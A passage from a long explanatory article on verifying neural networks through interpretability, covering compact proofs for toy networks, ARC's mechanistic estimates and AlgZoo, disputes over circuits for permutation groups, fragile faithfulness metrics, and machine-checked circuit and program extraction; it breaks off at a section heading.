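This turns a question about the network into a textbook question about how far a sum of rectangles can be from the true area. For the main non-linear part of the calculation, the curve's slope is never more than 2, which limits how far the curve can be from the top of each rectangle. One pass over the neurons gives a bound that holds for all 205,379 combinations of two inputs and a candidate answer.

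The bound is loose. For the four circles that the main network uses, the actual error is 3 to 5 per cent of the average size of the integral, while the proved bounds are 48 to 70 per cent. Yip and colleagues give 85 per cent as a naive bound. They know roughly why their proved bounds are too high. Some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, and these errors partly cancel, but the researchers found no efficient way to calculate by how much. The compounding problem therefore reappears even in a single, well-understood layer. The bound also applies to the MLP's output and doesn't by itself guarantee that the network gives the right answer.

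The study also shows how much a small unexplained part can matter. The Pizza formula should describe this network's scores, but it explained only 86 per cent of their variance, while the Clock formula explained 98 per cent. This is because most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. This second response strengthens the right answer for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza method is weakest. A proof that treated this response as noise would have to assume it did harm, even though it helps.

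Networks trained in the same way vary in how well they fit the explanation. Of 151 networks, 100 had the expected match between each neuron's input and output frequencies. In those 100, the integral was a good approximation for 82 per cent of the circles, and the median bound for these circles was 40 per cent. An auditor would therefore need to repeat the calculation for each new network, even one with the same architecture and training data, but this takes little effort compared with the rest of the method.

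### Compact proofs for language models

The operation counts above leave out the human work of understanding each network and writing an argument for it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) calls this work the main obstacle to applying compact proofs to larger models and describes how to automate it. Its main experiments use a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories.

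*Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes building proofs from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that uses the same features to describe every layer of a model. A general procedure for doing this would work on any model for which researchers can train a crosscoder. The proof goes through the model one layer at a time. The error bound after each layer is the previous bound multiplied by the most that the layer can amplify a difference, plus any new error the features introduce. If each layer could at most triple a difference, an error at the start could grow 81-fold over four layers.

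Much of the new error arises because the proof treats each neuron as responding to a single feature. On average, the largest feature in an ordinary crosscoder supplies only about 30 per cent of a neuron's total feature input, and the proof has to count the rest as error. The researchers raised this share to 60 per cent by adding a penalty during the crosscoder's training, and it still reproduced the model's internal values almost as accurately. Higher shares reduced its accuracy.

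The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. They also concern the model's average error on its training data, which anyone can measure exactly by running the model on it. A successful proof of this kind would show that the crosscoder explains the model well but would not cover new inputs. Nobody appears to have produced an informative compact proof for a complete language model.

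### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the study by Gross and colleagues, has turned to the weaker goal of estimating a network's average behaviour from its structure, without proving a bound. A proof has to allow for the worst case in anything unexplained, but someone making an estimate can presume that two quantities are unrelated unless there is a known reason for a connection. In the invented network above, this would give an error of about e after five layers instead of 100,000e. The estimate comes with no guarantee, because the presumption could be wrong.

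ARC calls such an estimate "mechanistic" if it follows from the structure of the network and doesn't treat a sample of inputs as representative. For example, suppose someone uses a rough argument to estimate that a network's average output is 0, then tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would use 1 for those hundred inputs but would still use an average of 0 for the rest, until someone found a reason why the output is always 1.

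ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains why this might be worth the effort. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so random testing would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to detect it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results. ARC hopes eventually to train models until the estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low. The estimate would have to stay accurate even as training pushes the model towards whatever the estimate misses.

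ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than its weights, that makes a mechanistic estimate at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. People don't have to understand the explanation. ARC expects that an algorithm will use it and that it will often be as incomprehensible as the network. On this view, recognising a formula such as BM25 may be a useful start, but most of what an estimate needs will have no familiar name.

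The estimator also doesn't have to be able to check that the explanation is true. ARC proposes to build the explanation alongside the network during training and to show that the estimates are accurate on average over the randomness of training. That may be enough for a developer, but an outside auditor would have to trust the developer's explanation. Anyone can check a compact proof against the weights, so it doesn't require this trust.

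### Three very small networks

In January 2026, ARC released a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as a test for this approach. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes three recurrent networks that read a list of numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest network has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It has no constant terms and uses ReLUs, so the difference between its two output scores has the form a₀ · x₀ − a₁ · x₁, with different positive coefficients in each of six regions. In four regions, the coefficients differ in the direction that gives the right answer. In the other two, they should be equal, but they differ by about 1 part in 2¹¹. This tilts the boundary between the two answers away from the line x₀ = x₁, and the network is wrong in the thin sliver between the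 boundary and that line. The sliver contains about 1 in 2π · 2¹¹ inputs, or one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Estimating the accuracy this precisely by sampling would take tens of thousands of inputs.

ARC also uses this network to illustrate "surprise accounting", its test for whether an explanation is complete. The idea is to add up how surprising the explanation's findings are, in bits, and how surprising the network's accuracy still is once one knows them. A yes-or-no finding that could equally well have gone the other way costs one bit. The total for this network is about 40:

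- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of four of them is larger or smaller than 1
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the other two regions, at 11 bits each
- close to 0 bits for the accuracy, because the calculation is almost exact

An explanation is complete if the total is at most the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. Otherwise, the explanation still contains coincidences that training doesn't account for. ARC considers 40 bits plausible here, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. This is a judgment, because ARC doesn't measure the optimisation directly.

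The second network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Checking every region would be wasteful even for a network this small, so ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands the network. The researchers also used what they learned to build a version by hand that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

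The third network has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC found parts of a recognisable algorithm in it. One neuron approximately stores the largest number before the latest one (or zero, if all of those are negative). Another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. If the list begins 3, 7, 5, the first neuron goes from 0 to 3 to 7, and the second from 3 to 4 to 0. Other neurons compute the maximum with one earlier number left out. These maxima help with the task because leaving out the largest number makes the second largest the maximum. ARC extended this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten of these maxima and is right 99 per cent of the time.

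Even so, ARC could not use these findings to estimate the trained network's accuracy as well as sampling does. The findings cover 5 of the network's 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 have dense connections that are harder to interpret. The descriptions of the five are approximate, and the errors are more significant for the more complex neurons. The handmade network doesn't help, because most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in it.

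Sampling is hard to beat here because it takes so little compute. One run of the network takes about 3,000 multiplications, so a laptop can do 10,000 runs in well under a second. That gives the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points (one standard error, √(0.953 · 0.047 / 10,000)). An estimate based on recognising the running maxima would have to predict the network's 4.7 per cent of failures, which the ideal algorithm doesn't have.

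ARC posed an open challenge to design a method that matches sampling on the 432-parameter network using the same amount of compute. To rule out lucky guesses, the method has to do well on average over many noisy versions of the network. Nobody appears to have met the challenge as of December 2026, although readers of the post soon found more structure in the network. One reader closely matched the values of four neurons using the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest occurred. Another reported that the network is right every time if all but the two largest numbers are set to zero. Its errors on ordinary lists therefore seem to come from interference by the other eight numbers, and a description of the main algorithm would leave out this interference. An ARC researcher replied that a method would have to derive such patterns from the weights, whereas the readers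 had found them by running the network.

### Progress on untrained networks

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Its method describes the values in each layer by their averages, how they vary together and, for more precision, how far they depart from a normal distribution. It calculates these quantities one layer at a time, without running any inputs through the network.

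For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method beat sampling across a wide range of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger for rare outputs, which matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for sufficiently wide networks of fixed depth, one version of the method needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor equal to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, not ReLUs, and requires fairly high precision. It concerns the average error over random choices of weights, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for any one network.

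These results are for random networks, which have no algorithm to recognise. The method works because random weights keep the more complicated relationships between neurons small enough to ignore, but training can make those relationships large. ARC expects the method to fail in the worst case even when only the second layer of a two-layer network is trained, and has reported partial progress on a different method for that case.

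In 2026, ARC also launched a public contest to improve its estimates, again for random networks rather than the trained ones in AlgZoo. The second stage opened in June with 32-layer networks, four times as deep as those in the warm-up, and more than $150,000 in prizes, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). The greater depth makes it a harder test of whether small errors stay small from layer to layer, but success would not settle how to estimate the behaviour of trained networks.

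## How can a recognised algorithm give false confidence?

A guarantee from a compact proof holds even if the explanation behind it is mistaken, but very few networks have such a proof. Researchers usually judge an explanation by how well it fits the network's outputs and by whether interventions on the network have the effects it predicts. Wrong or incomplete explanations can do well on both tests. For example, two teams studied small networks that compose permutations (reorderings of a list) and disagreed about the result, reporting different algorithms for the same task.

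### A dispute over reshuffling five objects

There are 120 ways to reshuffle five objects in a row, including leaving them all in place. Doing two reshuffles in turn has the same effect as some single reshuffle. For example, swapping the first two objects and then swapping whatever is in second and third place moves the first object to third place and the next two up by one. Every reshuffle also has an opposite that undoes it. Mathematicians call a collection of operations with these properties a group. The numbers on a clock form another group, combined by addition.

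The networks take two reshuffles and score each of the 120 possible results. They have a single hidden layer of ReLUs and only 14,400 possible inputs.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. One can write each reshuffle as a five-by-five grid of zeros and ones, so that multiplying two grids gives the grid for doing both reshuffles. To test a candidate answer, one multiplies the result by the grid that undoes the candidate and adds up the diagonal. The sum is the number of objects back where they started, which is five for the right answer and at most three for any other. The networks use more compact matrices that work in a similar way.

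*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) concluded instead that the networks use cosets. The 24 reshuffles that move the first object to third place form one coset. On this account, each neuron checks for one coset. For the neuron that checks for this one, part of the input depends on where the first reshuffle puts the first object, and the rest on which place the second reshuffle moves to third. If these are the same place, the two parts cancel and the neuron stays off. When the neuron is on, it raises the scores of the 96 reshuffles outside the coset. Every active neuron raises the right answer's score, but a wrong answer puts at least one object in the wrong place, so it should miss some of the increases.

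Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that Chughtai's and Stander's teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai's team did not explain how ReLUs multiply matrices, and Stander's team did not explain how strongly a neuron responds when its inputs don't cancel.

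Both teams had missed a set of points in the networks' weights. In four dimensions, five points can all be equally far apart, like the corners of a tetrahedron in three dimensions. Each reshuffle of the objects corresponds to a movement of this shape that rearranges its points. If one direction counts as "up", each point has a height. Each neuron handles one ordered pair of points and uses its ReLU to compute how much higher one is than the other.

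Undoing both input reshuffles from a candidate answer leaves a reshuffle of the five points. For this set of points, the formula that Wu and colleagues found simplifies to

score = C − c · Σ max(0, new height − old height)

where the sum covers the five points, and C and c are positive constants. For the right answer there is nothing left over, so no point moves and the score is C. Any other candidate raises at least one point, provided all the heights differ, so it scores less.

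The new account also explains why networks learn these matrices much more often than another set of four-by-four matrices that could do the same job, which had been a puzzle. The reason seems to be that these matrices require fewer neurons. Their five points need at least 25 neurons, while the other set's ten points need at least 100.

### Proofs for 100 networks

Under this formula, the gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong one is the same for every input, so one run of an idealised network is enough to measure it. A program can then bound how far the real network's scores are from the ideal ones on each input. The real network must be right wherever the gap is larger than that bound.

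Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, which got almost every input right. Proofs based on the coset account could not guarantee accuracy above 0 per cent for any of them. Proofs based on the new account guaranteed 50.4 per cent on average and took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. The guarantee was at least 95 per cent for 45 networks and about zero for roughly half, so few networks were near the average.

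Of the 100 networks, 45 did not fit the new account. In some of these, the "up" direction varied from neuron to neuron, and in others, some pairs of points had no neuron. The 55 networks that did fit had an average guarantee of 91.7 per cent, which implies that the other 45 had almost no guarantee. Ordinary tests would not have separated the two groups, because both gave the right answers. The earlier accounts would not have separated them either, because all the networks had the properties that Chughtai's and Stander's teams had described.

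An auditor who carefully explained one of these networks and assumed the explanation applied to the next would have been wrong nearly half the time, even though the networks all had the same architecture, task and training method.

The coset account's score of zero does not show that it is false. To build a proof, Wu and colleagues had to turn an informal description into exact assumptions and assume the worst case for everything it left open. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. The description also omitted the constant that the network adds to each answer's score. So although a good bound is strong evidence for an explanation, a poor one may only mean that nobody has found the right proof.

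### Interventions that support the wrong account

Stander's team had tested the coset account with interventions, and the results agreed with it. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is a prime number, this group contains no smaller groups except the trivial one, so there are no useful cosets and the coset account can't be true. The results were similar anyway:

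| Intervention | Accuracy, reshuffles | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace each ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value also reduced the loss sharply in both cases, but this is not necessarily evidence for the coset account. ReLU(x) equals (x + |x|)/2, and the x/2 terms add up to zero in the formula that Wu and colleagues found. Using |x| instead therefore roughly doubles the useful signal, with or without cosets.

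These interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results were poor evidence for it because other algorithms predict the same results. The evidence for BM25 in the ranker has a similar problem, because other term-matching formulas would pass most of the tests that Lu and colleagues ran. A better test would use cases where BM25 and the most similar formulas predict different results.

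### When many explanations fit

In the reshuffling dispute, one account turned out to include what both teams had seen, but often there may be no such account. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that each compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed. On average, there were about 536 ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with the neurons' values.

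The researchers also started from the algorithm. XOR can be built from simpler gates in more than one way, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that, under intervention, behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. This gives some hope for large language models, which also use the same weights for many tasks, but Méloux and colleagues did not test any.

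The best reply to their result, which they give themselves, is that an explanation may not need to be unique if it helps predict or control the network. For verification, this is mostly right. If someone proves that a formula stays within ε of the network on every input in a domain, the guarantee holds even if other formulas would have worked as well. Uniqueness matters when there is no such proof. Two algorithms that agree on every tested input can disagree on an untested one, and an auditor who has found only one of them has no warning of this.

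People may be inclined to accept one explanation and stop looking for others. Méloux and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people prefer a single coherent explanation and want a definite conclusion. A familiar formula such as BM25 offers both, so it could easily seem better supported than it is. However, this research is about explanations in general and doesn't measure how much a familiar formula changes people's trust in a network.

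Matches like the 159 for XOR become even easier to find when researchers allow more flexible mappings between an algorithm and a network. To test for an algorithm, they often choose one of its variables and look for where the network stores it. They then patch the values there and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Because the variable may be spread across many neurons, they usually train a mapping that first rotates the network's internal values to isolate it.

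A rotation is a linear mapping, but the definition of a match doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any invertible mapping is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that some setting of the layer's values could produce each output. The mapping can then recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and set internal values that make the network give that answer, so in effect the mapping runs the algorithm and the network only outputs the result.

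In practice, an algorithm can be matched even to a network that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. When they used a small neural network to map the algorithm onto the models, they found near-perfect matches even in untrained models with random weights. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

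One remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which makes the test much more demanding. But there is good evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which the test would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. They also point out that their theorem doesn't guarantee that such a mapping can be learned from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. A simple precaution is to run the same search on an untrained network. If it finds the algorithm there too, the match probably comes from the mapping rather than from anything the network has learned. The evidence for BM25 is less exposed to this problem, because Lu and colleagues fitted a simple regression and a version with random inputs failed, although they did not try an untrained ranker.

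Some researchers doubt linear mappings as well. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that an intervention on a combination of neurons can change the output by activating a normally dormant pathway, which creates the illusion that the network uses that combination. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under that definition, and that the examples were artefacts of how Makelov's team trained and evaluated the mappings. The dispute is partly about purpose. A mapping that reliably controls the output may be good enough for editing a network, even if it misdescribes how the network normally works, but it would be a poor basis for predicting what the network does without intervention.

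### Scores that depend on the test

Researchers often use a faithfulness score to summarise how good a circuit is. A widely studied circuit in GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Its score compares how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John" before and after researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. The researchers who found the circuit reported that it preserves 87 per cent of this preference.

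Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recalculated the score with small changes to the method:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between parts instead of whole parts | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Insert values from another sentence instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every position in the text, not only those outside the circuit's description | Lower |
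| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Higher |

A score over 100 per cent means that the circuit favours the right name by a wider margin than the whole model does. The score can also be arbitrary, because it depends on how the results are averaged. Suppose the model's margin is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Comparing the average margins gives 2 / 2.5, or 80 per cent. Averaging the two percentages, 50 and 200, gives 125 per cent. Neither calculation is wrong, but someone who saw only "80 per cent faithful" would not guess that the circuit's margin is half the model's on one sentence and double it on the other.

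These differences are partly legitimate, because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program for calculating what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries information about position, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the calculation, but replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, so whether the connection seems to belong to the circuit depends on the ablation. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared to make mistakes on this network, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it.

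A faithfulness score is meaningful if the researchers state exactly what they removed and what they put in its place. But it can't be compared with a score from another method, and it doesn't bound the residual error. If an auditor required circuits to be "at least 90 per cent faithful", people could meet that standard by choosing a convenient ablation.

The circuits themselves also vary. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, reran popular circuit-finding methods on 100 random resamples of the same data, using GPT-2 and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They also changed the wording of the prompts and the settings of the methods. The resulting circuits often had very different connections, partly because the measured importance of a connection varies a lot from input to input, even when researchers calculate it exactly.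 A cut-off for importance can therefore include a connection in one sample and exclude it in the next.

Better methods may fix some of this. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a method whose circuits vary less when the data are resampled, with similar faithfulness. It also reports that different sentence templates for the same task use distinct circuits, and recommends searching for each separately. Separate searches would make the results more consistent, but each circuit would be narrower and might reveal little about how the model handles the same task when it is worded differently.

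### Averages, worst cases and unfamiliar inputs

A circuit can match the network well on average and still fail on some inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full network. For each circuit, it paired each of 1,000 ordinary inputs with each of 1,000 inputs that supplied the replacement values, for a million pairs in total. It measured the difference between the circuit's predictions and the network's by KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

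The circuit for completing sentences with a name had an average divergence of 5.15 and a maximum of 14.64. Many of its worst failures involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit become active in those sentences. A circuit for completing descriptions of Python functions tended to predict "file" when the replacement values came from a function with a parameter called "file", even though the function it was describing had no such parameter.

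The third circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year, matched the full network much more closely. Its maximum divergence was 5.31, about the same as the name circuit's average, and in its ten worst cases it still agreed with the full network on the most likely answer. The worst cases were also understandable, since most combined a sentence with a very late starting year, which leaves few valid answers, with replacement values from a very early year.

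The test was harsher than the ones used to find the circuits. In the original test of the name circuit, the replacement sentence differed only in the names, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also let the object and the place differ. This probably explains some of the high average, because the ablated parts then carried misleading information about the whole sentence. Even so, none of the sentences was unusual or adversarial, so an auditor would have to expect larger failures from inputs chosen to cause them.

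Unfamiliar inputs cause a related problem. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. The networks appeared to have learned something like an existing human-written algorithm for transformers, in which the first layer works out how deeply nested each position is and the second finds the most recent unmatched bracket at the right depth.

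The researchers then simplified the second layer, as people often do when they interpret a network. They used singular value decomposition to keep only the largest components of the vectors that determine where the layer attends. With four dimensions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of brackets. On new patterns, the original was almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. The main components seem to capture coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, which is often enough for familiar patterns. The original also used finer details, which mattered mainly on new patterns.

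Another simplification was closer to the textbook algorithm. It put all of the second layer's attention on the best-matching bracket instead of spreading some of it over others. This version matched the original on new patterns, but did slightly better on brackets nested more than ten deep, where the original was right only about 75 per cent of the time. For verification, this is the more worrying error, because someone who proved that the clean algorithm handles deep nesting would wrongly conclude that the network does so reliably.

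Friedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in somewhat larger networks that they trained to complete Java code. When they simplified one attention head, which seems to copy words from earlier in the text, the network's predictions for repeated words matched the original's 75 per cent of the time in Java and as little as 61 per cent in other programming languages. More deeply nested brackets in Java caused no clear gap, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

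These were small networks, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that the gaps might also shrink if people used a wider range of inputs when choosing what to keep, but this only helps with kinds of input that someone has thought of. Without a proven bound on the residual error, an auditor can at best test the simplified model against the original on inputs that differ from those used to build it, and trust it only on the kinds of input where the two agree.

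### Benchmarks with known circuits

Researchers can find out how often these methods mislead people by testing them on networks whose circuits are already known. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) describes how a benchmark called InterpBench provides such networks. Its designers start with a short program in RASP, the language into which Huang and colleagues decompiled transformers. A compiler called Tracr turns the program into the weights of a transformer. Compiled weights look unnatural, so the designers train a new transformer that has the same circuit but weights more like those of an ordinary network.

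A method for finding circuits gives each connection a score, and researchers can check whether the connections in the known circuit score highest. On 16 test cases, the two methods that Tan and colleagues developed had median AUROCs of about 0.95, where AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit scores higher than one outside it.

An AUROC of 0.95 is less reassuring than it sounds because most connections in a network are usually outside the circuit. Suppose a network has 1,000 connections and 50 of them form the circuit. With an AUROC of 0.95, a typical connection in the circuit would rank below about 48 of the 950 outside it (0.05 · 950). Someone who took the top 50 connections could therefore miss a good part of the circuit and include many connections that don't belong to it.

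The benchmarks help expose bad methods, since a method that can't find a deliberately built circuit is unlikely to find one produced by training. Good results are harder to interpret. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to these partly artificial networks and note that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Miller and colleagues found that even in a compiled network, which circuit is correct can depend on the kind of ablation.

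The benchmark networks also contain a short program by design. The language models that Nikankin and colleagues studied seemed to do arithmetic with many partial rules. A method that reliably recovers short programs might pick out a neat formula in such a model and leave out the rest. Adding networks known to lack a plausible algorithm would let researchers measure how often a method reports it anyway. The modulo-53 networks served this purpose for the coset account, and the untrained language models served it for flexible mappings.

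## Can the algorithm be extracted or built in so that a machine can check it?

Several wrong or incomplete explanations had passed their authors' tests. Researchers have tried three ways to get a machine-checked proof instead: certifying that a circuit agrees with the network it came from, extracting a program and checking the program, and building a network around a program. A certified circuit is guaranteed to agree with the original network, though so far only close to particular inputs. A proof about an extracted program applies to the network only if someone also proves that the two agree. If researchers rebuild a network around a program, the proof covers at most the rebuilt network, not the original.

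### Certifying that a circuit agrees with the network

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to find circuits in four small vision networks. They hold everything outside the circuit at zero and require that, for every image z in a small region around some chosen images,

|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ

Here δ plays the part of ε, the bound on the residual error that a transferred guarantee needs.

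A verifier normally analyses one network at a time. Hadad and colleagues therefore join a copy of the circuit to the full network, so that both receive the same image and the combined network outputs both sets of scores. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, then tries to prove that the scores never differ by more than δ. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search with a check on sampled images instead of a proof:

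| Images | Sampled circuits that were robust throughout the region | Average parts in circuit (sampled, proved) | Average seconds per circuit (sampled, proved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19% | 12.6, 15.8 | 0.31, 612 |
| Everyday objects | 47% | 16.5, 19.2 | 0.23, 2,971 |
| Traffic signs | 28% | 28.9, 29.6 | 0.11, 991 |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft | 10% | 5.8, 6.8 | 0.01, 180 |

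In the digit network, the parts are single neurons, and in the others they are filters, which scan the image for a small pattern. On every dataset, more than half of the circuits that agreed with the network on samples failed somewhere in the surrounding region. The certified circuits are only slightly larger, but finding them took thousands of times as long.

Miller and colleagues had found that ordinary circuit scores depend on the values researchers substitute for the rest of the network. Hadad and colleagues also addressed this problem. The verifier can prove that a circuit stays within δ for any values the other parts could take on images in the region. Of the circuits chosen by setting the other parts to zero or to averages, only 33 to 63 per cent met this standard. Finding circuits that provably met it took 3 to 90 minutes each.

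A toy example in the paper shows why it is hard to tell whether a circuit contains unnecessary parts. Suppose a circuit should output x₂ and does so by taking the XOR of x₂, x₁ and x₁ again. The output is right because the two copies of x₁ cancel out. Removing any one of the three signals makes the output wrong, which suggests that all three are necessary, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves x₂. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this mistake under certain conditions, roughly when adding parts to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful.

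These certificates are the closest anyone has come to a proven residual error between a whole network and a circuit inside it. They don't yet make the network easier to verify, because the verifier has to analyse the full network and the circuit together, which is at least as much work as analysing the network alone. The extra work could be worthwhile if people then used the small circuit for many other proofs, but each circuit here covers only the neighbourhood of one batch of images. Each circuit is also still part of a neural network, and the researchers did not identify an algorithm in it. To certify the BM25 account in this way, someone would have to replace the circuit with the formula and bound how far its output can differ from that of a 12-layer ranker, on text instead of images.

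### Extracting a program and checking the program

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to automate the whole process of turning a network into a program. They trained small recurrent networks on 62 tasks involving lists of numbers, such as keeping a running total, and looked for the smallest network with a perfect test score on each task. Their method then simplified the weights, grouped the network's internal states into clusters, and searched for short formulas that describe how the network moves between clusters.

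One network learned to add binary numbers digit by digit, starting with the lowest. Its internal states fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the current answer digit and the carry. The method turned this into a short Python program. If c and d are the next digits of the two numbers and b is the carry, the next digit of the answer is b XOR c XOR d, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of b, c and d are 1. This is the ripple-carry adder, which engineers have long built into computer chips.

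The researchers translated the program by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof system, and proved that it adds any two ten-digit binary numbers correctly, except that it drops any final carry. There are only about a million such pairs, so a computer could also have tried them all. More importantly, the proof covers only the program. The evidence for the network is a test, which the researchers counted as passed if the network got every example right in any one batch of 65,536.

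The method produced a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when asked to write programs from examples, but failed 13 of the 32 that the method solved. All 62 networks had learned their task, so the method failed on nearly half of the working networks. Some networks were too noisy for the method to recover exact whole numbers from their internal states. Others stored information in continuous values that don't form clusters, for example when working out whether a list contains more ones or zeros.

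An extracted program can be correct but look odd. For example, the one that computes a running total starts at 884, subtracts each new number, and outputs 884 minus the result. A proof checker can easily handle this, so an extracted program doesn't have to be elegant to be useful for verification.

In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) showed how to check programs in C-RASP, a RASP-family language whose main operation is counting. For example, a C-RASP program can recognise balanced brackets by counting the opening and closing brackets so far. The string is balanced if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the two counts are equal at the end. Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that already has good checking tools. The checker can prove that two programs accept exactly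 the same strings, however long, or return a string on which they differ. No method can settle every such question, so the checker may run out of time.

They also wrote a program that learns C-RASP programs from examples by making small random changes and mostly keeping the improvements. For balanced brackets, the best program it learned from examples alone was right on 99.5 per cent of test strings. In another experiment, they supplied a correct program and searched for a smaller equivalent. Each time the checker found a string on which the two programs differed, they added it to the examples. After 21 rounds and about 70 seconds, they had a program that provably recognises balanced brackets of any length. The method succeeded on 15 of 18 tasks within the 300-second limit, and on 11 when the supplied program specified only part of the task and the rest had to be learned from examples.

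However, Jiang and colleagues don't extract any of these programs from a transformer. The connection to transformers is a conjecture that C-RASP can express every task on which they learn to generalize to longer inputs. Even if the conjecture is true, it can't be used to identify which program a particular transformer has learned. Someone could combine the checker with the decompilation method of Huang and colleagues, which starts from a trained transformer, but the programs this method produces may disagree with the network on up to one input in ten.

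Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, took a circuit for closing quotation marks, trained a small ReLU network to imitate it, and wrote a program that matched it on every example in a dataset. A solver then compared the program with the ReLU network on a larger set of possible inputs and found a disagreement. Given an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark, the program output a double quotation mark, while the circuit and the ReLU network output a single one. The program's answer looks right, since the open quotation mark is a double one. So someone could have proved that the program closes quotations properly and wrongly concluded that the circuit does too. For a similar circuit that counts brackets, the solver proved that the program and the ReLU network agree on the whole set.

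### Replacing the network with provable code

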